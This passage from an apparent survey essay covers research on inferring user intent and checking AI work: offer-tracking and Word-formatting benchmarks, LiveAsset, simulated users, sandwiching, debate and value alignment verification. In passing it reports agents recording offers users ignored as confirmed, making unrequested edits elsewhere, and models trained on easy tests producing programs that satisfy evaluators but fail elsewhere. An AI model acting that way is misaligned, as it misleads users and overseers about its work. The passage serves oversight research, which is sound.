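Such misunderstandings affect the quality of the help. People compared pairs of replies from Gemini 3.1 Pro, one written with a correct description of what the user wanted and one without. They rated 40% of the pairs as ties and preferred the reply written with the description in 85.8% of the rest.

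The researchers knew what each person wanted because the scenes followed scripts, much as in a cued task. Software generated 1,801 of the scenes, and 30 actors performed the other 277. Human reviewers then checked the descriptions against the recordings. The actors didn't need the help they asked for, so the scenes can't show how models would do with people whose wants are less clear than the scripted ones.

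### An offer that the user never accepted

An assistant's memory can contain plans that the user never agreed to. *Knowing the User Is Not Knowing What We Established* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes an assistant that offers to decline future sales pitches without checking first. One user accepts the offer and another ignores it. When a pitch arrives weeks later, the assistant should decline it for the first user but ask the second.

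The benchmark contains 160 scenarios of this kind. A system gets credit only if it both acts when the user accepted the offer and asks when the user ignored it, so one that always acts or always asks scores zero. Across four memory systems and four language models, the best score was 0.23. Choosing between acting and asking by coin toss would score 0.25 on average, though the comparison is rough because an agent can also do something else.

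Giving the models the whole conversation didn't solve the problem. Their scores ranged from 0.03 to 0.14, and in 71% of the errors the researchers traced under this condition, the evidence of what the user had accepted was available. Reminding a model of an offer without saying whether the user had accepted it could make things worse. With one memory system, Qwen carried out 26% of the offers that the user had ignored, and 53% when the researchers added the text of the offers to its memory.

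The researchers also tested two complete personal agents, Hermes and OpenJarvis. When these agents kept an ignored offer in memory, they recorded it as confirmed or as a fact about the user 86% to 100% of the time. Anyone who later checked the agent's actions against its memory would find that they matched. The drinks robot's log had the same fault, because it recorded every tea the robot served as the drink the woman wanted.

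The software checked a separate record of each offer before any consequential action. The record listed who made the offer, whether the user accepted it and when it applied. With the full conversation available, this raised DeepSeek's score from 0.06 to 0.56 and Qwen's from 0.13 to 0.49, but both models still got about half of the pairs wrong.

Real agreement is often less clear than in the benchmark. In a collection of real conversations with chatbots, users accepted 41.3% of the assistant's proposals only implicitly and didn't take up 24.3% at all. In the researchers' tests, agents behaved much the same whether users had implicitly accepted a proposal or not taken it up.

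### Formatting that someone had already chosen

Researchers can also check an assistant's guesses against finished work. In *WordInferBench*, Ding, Park and colleagues (2026) took real Word documents, reset the formatting of one item, such as a table or a paragraph, and asked agents to restore it. The correct answer was the original formatting, which someone had chosen before the test existed. Each document also contained a similar item with identical formatting, so the agents had something to infer the answer from.

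The researchers wrote three instructions for each of 280 edits. An edit passed only if every property that needed changing was right. The best agent was Claude Code running the model Opus 4.6:

| What the instruction provides | Best agent | People |
|---|---|---|
| A list of every change | 62.9% | 50.0% |
| The name of another item to match | 77.1% | 43.3% |
| Only the item to fix, with the changes left to infer | 40.7% | 34.0% |

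Nine annotators edited the documents before seeing the originals, so the originals couldn't influence their edits. They then compared their edits with the originals and reported unclear instructions and doubtful answers. The researchers revised some tasks and removed others, keeping 280 of the 312 candidate tasks.

When people had to infer the changes, only about a third of their edits passed. Ding and colleagues found that people generally made changes correctly but overlooked others. People got 70.1% of the separate properties right, compared with 59.3% for the best agent. The low pass rate is therefore partly due to strict scoring. A real user might be satisfied with an edit that failed the test, or care a great deal about the one property it missed.

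Many of the agents' failures came from carrying out the edits rather than from misunderstanding the request. GPT-5.5 succeeded 81.2% of the time when it only had to choose a suitable item to copy. It completed only 55.4% of the edits correctly even when the instruction listed every change and left nothing to infer.

Agents sometimes made changes nobody had asked for. When the best agent had to infer the edit, about one in ten of its documents failed a check for changes elsewhere in the document. A user who looked only at the table she had asked about wouldn't notice them.

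### A system that checks its own interpretation

In these four tests, someone other than the system supplied the right answer, but a manager who asks for a reminder program has no such answer to compare it with. Liu and colleagues built LiveAsset to address this problem. It learns from a user's corrections and checks later work against what it has learned.

In LiveAsset, a language model looks at the work before a correction, the correction, and the revised work. It writes down what the user seems to want, why, and how to tell whether a result meets the requirement. In one example, the user wants a script for a hair styler review but objects to a claim about time saved because she has never timed it. LiveAsset records that personal claims must reflect her experience and that "[My time]" should stand in for an unknown figure. If a later draft contains "I save 10 min.", a checker sends it back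 before she sees it.

On a set of research and reporting tasks, LiveAsset with GPT-6 Luna met 92.5% of the requirements that simulated users had revealed earlier. The same model met 21.8% without access to the earlier conversations and 80.1% with full transcripts. With LiveAsset's final check switched off, the score was still 88.3%, so most of the improvement came from giving the model the learned requirements at the start.

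The final check is circular because, in these tests, the same model did the work, wrote the requirements and judged whether the work met them. If the model misreads a correction, it then judges the work against that misreading.

Suppose the manager complains that the reminder program sends too many messages. She means the copies sent to her own phone, but the assistant turns off all repeat reminders. Her phone goes quiet, so she is satisfied, and the system records "one reminder per dose" as her wish. Every later version of the program passes the check, and carers who miss the first reminder never get another.

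Liu and colleagues checked the results independently by having a different model, GPT-6.1 Sol, grade them against the benchmark's own criteria. In 4 of 40 runs with GPT-6 Luna and 6 of 38 with DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, the work passed LiveAsset's check but left at least one requirement unmet. For a system that turned corrections into fixed rules, the counts were much higher, at 19 of 40 and 16 of 38.

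When LiveAsset's check identified an unmet requirement, the revision fixed it in 18 of 19 cases. The check had missed most of the requirements that stayed unmet. A warning from such a system is therefore worth acting on, but a pass is much weaker evidence that nothing is wrong.

The outside grading counted only requirements that the simulated users had revealed, so a wish they never mentioned couldn't lower the score. LiveAsset's benefit was less consistent on new tasks. In one benchmark of related but different tasks, it scored 0.956 with GPT-6 Luna, slightly above the 0.933 for full transcripts. With DeepSeek, it scored 0.866, below the 0.957 for full transcripts.

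### What simulated users and model judges add

The simulated users in the LiveAsset study could see the task's criteria. After each attempt, they compared the work with the criteria, picked one or a few that it didn't meet, and complained about them. This gives researchers many repeatable corrections whose meaning they know. But a user who can't judge the work couldn't make most of these corrections. The manager won't complain about how her program handles the clock change, because she doesn't know anything is wrong. The study therefore shows what a system can learn from an unusually well-informed user.

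Simulated users may also react differently from real ones. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Intent Speaks Louder*, sorted people's messages to chatbots into six kinds of move, such as starting a new task, correcting a mistake or accepting an answer. When GPT-4o played the user without being told which move to make, it made the same kind of move as the real user 51% of the time. Some of the mismatches may not matter, because several replies can be reasonable at the same point in a conversation. But if a simulated user accepts an answer that a real one would have rejected, the assistant's error goes unnoticed.

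The same study shows how much a user's own reply adds to a guess about her intent. Wang and colleagues had a language model label the user's next move and compared its labels with those of experts. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for the agreement expected by chance and 1 for perfect agreement:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The model agreed with the experts on 87.9% of cases when it could read the user's next message (chance agreement about 32%, kappa 0.82). Agreement fell to 71.4% when the model had to predict the move from a profile of the user and the conversation so far (chance agreement about 29%, kappa 0.60).

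Inferring what someone wants is harder than either figure suggests. There were only six possible moves, and a label such as "correcting a mistake" doesn't specify what the user wants instead. The experts also gave their own reading of the messages, which may differ from what the writers meant.

Wang and colleagues then trained a simulated user that made the requested kind of move 86.6% of the time, as judged by a labelling model. The same model had supplied the labels and rewards used in training, so the simulator may have learned to satisfy that model even where experts would disagree with it.

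A language model that judges another system's work is most useful when it has information that the system lacks. In the study of overheard speech, the judge had a list of human-verified details and only had to decide whether an answer covered them. In the study of ignored offers, a model classified what the agents had done, and its labels agreed closely with those of human annotators (kappa of at least 0.80). A judge without a reference answer has to infer the user's intent and may make the same mistake as the assistant.

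An AI judge can be unreliable even when it has a reference answer. Ding and colleagues gave GPT-5.5 a checklist of 81 properties and images of pages with the original formatting and with the formatting reset. It found only about 35% of the differences, often missing small ones such as line spacing. Ordinary software avoids this problem by reading the properties from the file.

### When experts know the answer

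Researchers can test whether people can supervise an AI assistant in a field they don't understand by choosing a field where experts can judge the answers. Non-experts work with the assistant, without help from the experts, until they are ready to approve an answer. The experts then grade what they approved. This design is called sandwiching because the assistant's ability lies between that of the non-experts and that of the experts.

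Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, ran a simple version with answer keys in place of experts. Participants used an unreliable chatbot to help them answer specialist exam questions and questions about stories too long to read in the time allowed. They did better than either the chatbot alone or people without it. At least on these questions, people could use the chatbot's knowledge while rejecting some of its mistakes.

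In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024), two language models argued for opposing answers to a question about a text that the judge couldn't read. Human judges chose the right answer 88% of the time, compared with 60% without the debate. In the study by Wen and colleagues, a single model argued for its own answer, and evaluators accepted more wrong answers after the model was trained. An opposing model that points out an answer's weaknesses may therefore help someone who can't find them alone.

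The benefit of debate depends on the task. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, used weaker language models as judges. Debate helped the judges when the debaters had a text that the judges lacked. In other tasks, the results were mixed compared with letting the judge answer directly.

All these tests use questions with agreed answers. Sandwiching can therefore show whether a non-expert was right to accept a program as working, but an expert programmer can't tell from programming expertise alone what the care home's manager meant by "reminds".

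A sandwiching test of intent would need someone who knows what is wanted and can judge the work. For example, a care home manager who can program could write a full description of the reminder program she wants and seal it. She would give a colleague who can't program only the short request she would normally make. The colleague would work with the assistant until the program seemed right, and the manager would then grade it against the sealed description. This would measure how often a non-expert approves work based on a misunderstanding, at least for requests like hers. The result might not apply to users with less definite wishes, since few people could write such a full description.

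### A short exam for someone who knows the right values

Brown, Schneider and colleagues (2021), in *Value Alignment Verification*, asked how few questions a tester needs to establish that a robot's values match a person's. They define a robot as approximately aligned if, in every situation, its way of acting costs the person no more than a chosen amount ε:

value of the best way of acting − value of the robot's way of acting ≤ ε

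Both values are measured by the person's own standard, so the left-hand side is the regret. If ε is zero, the match must be exact.

Suppose a robot carries tea through a house, and the woman it serves considers a spill as bad as a ten-minute delay. The robot faces 100 choices between a quick route and a safer one. If the safer route takes two minutes longer and lowers the chance of a spill by 0.25, it is worth taking only if a spill is worse than 2 / 0.25 = 8 minutes of delay, so she would prefer the safer route. If it takes three minutes longer for the same reduction in risk, the break-even point is 3 / 0.25 = 12 minutes, so she would prefer the quick one.

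If none of the other 98 choices has a break-even point between 8 and 12 minutes, these two questions are enough to check the robot. A robot that answers both as she would must value a spill at between 8 and 12 minutes, so it will agree with her on the other 98 as well. Brown and colleagues proved a general version of this result for reward functions that add up weighted features, such as minutes and spills. Under certain conditions, a fixed number of questions is enough even for an infinite set of environments.

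Verification is easier than inference here because the tester already knows that avoiding a spill is worth ten minutes. A tester who thought it was worth five would choose questions near that figure and could pass a robot that takes too many risks. Years of watching the woman may not reveal the right figure, for the same reasons that reward functions are hard to identify, so someone has to know it from another source.

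The proof also assumes that the robot acts on the values it reveals in the test and that the list of features is complete. A robot that also gains from passing its charging station could answer both questions correctly and still take detours. If the tester can only observe the robot's actions, the methods are approximate and may pass a robot with the wrong values. An AI assistant based on a language model has no agreed list of features with a weight for each, so the guarantee doesn't apply to it.

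The care home manager can still use the idea, because she knows what the program should do in some cases even though she can't read it. Before she sees the program, someone can ask her what should happen if a carer doesn't confirm a dose, if two carers swap shifts, or if the clocks change during the night. A programmer can then run the program on those cases and compare the results with her answers.

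It would be best to hide some of the test cases from the assistant. Wen and colleagues found that a model rewarded for passing a few easy tests wrote programs that satisfied the evaluators but failed elsewhere. The manager also needs help thinking of cases, preferably from someone who has run medication rounds, because an assistant that overlooked the second reminder when writing the program may overlook it again when suggesting tests.
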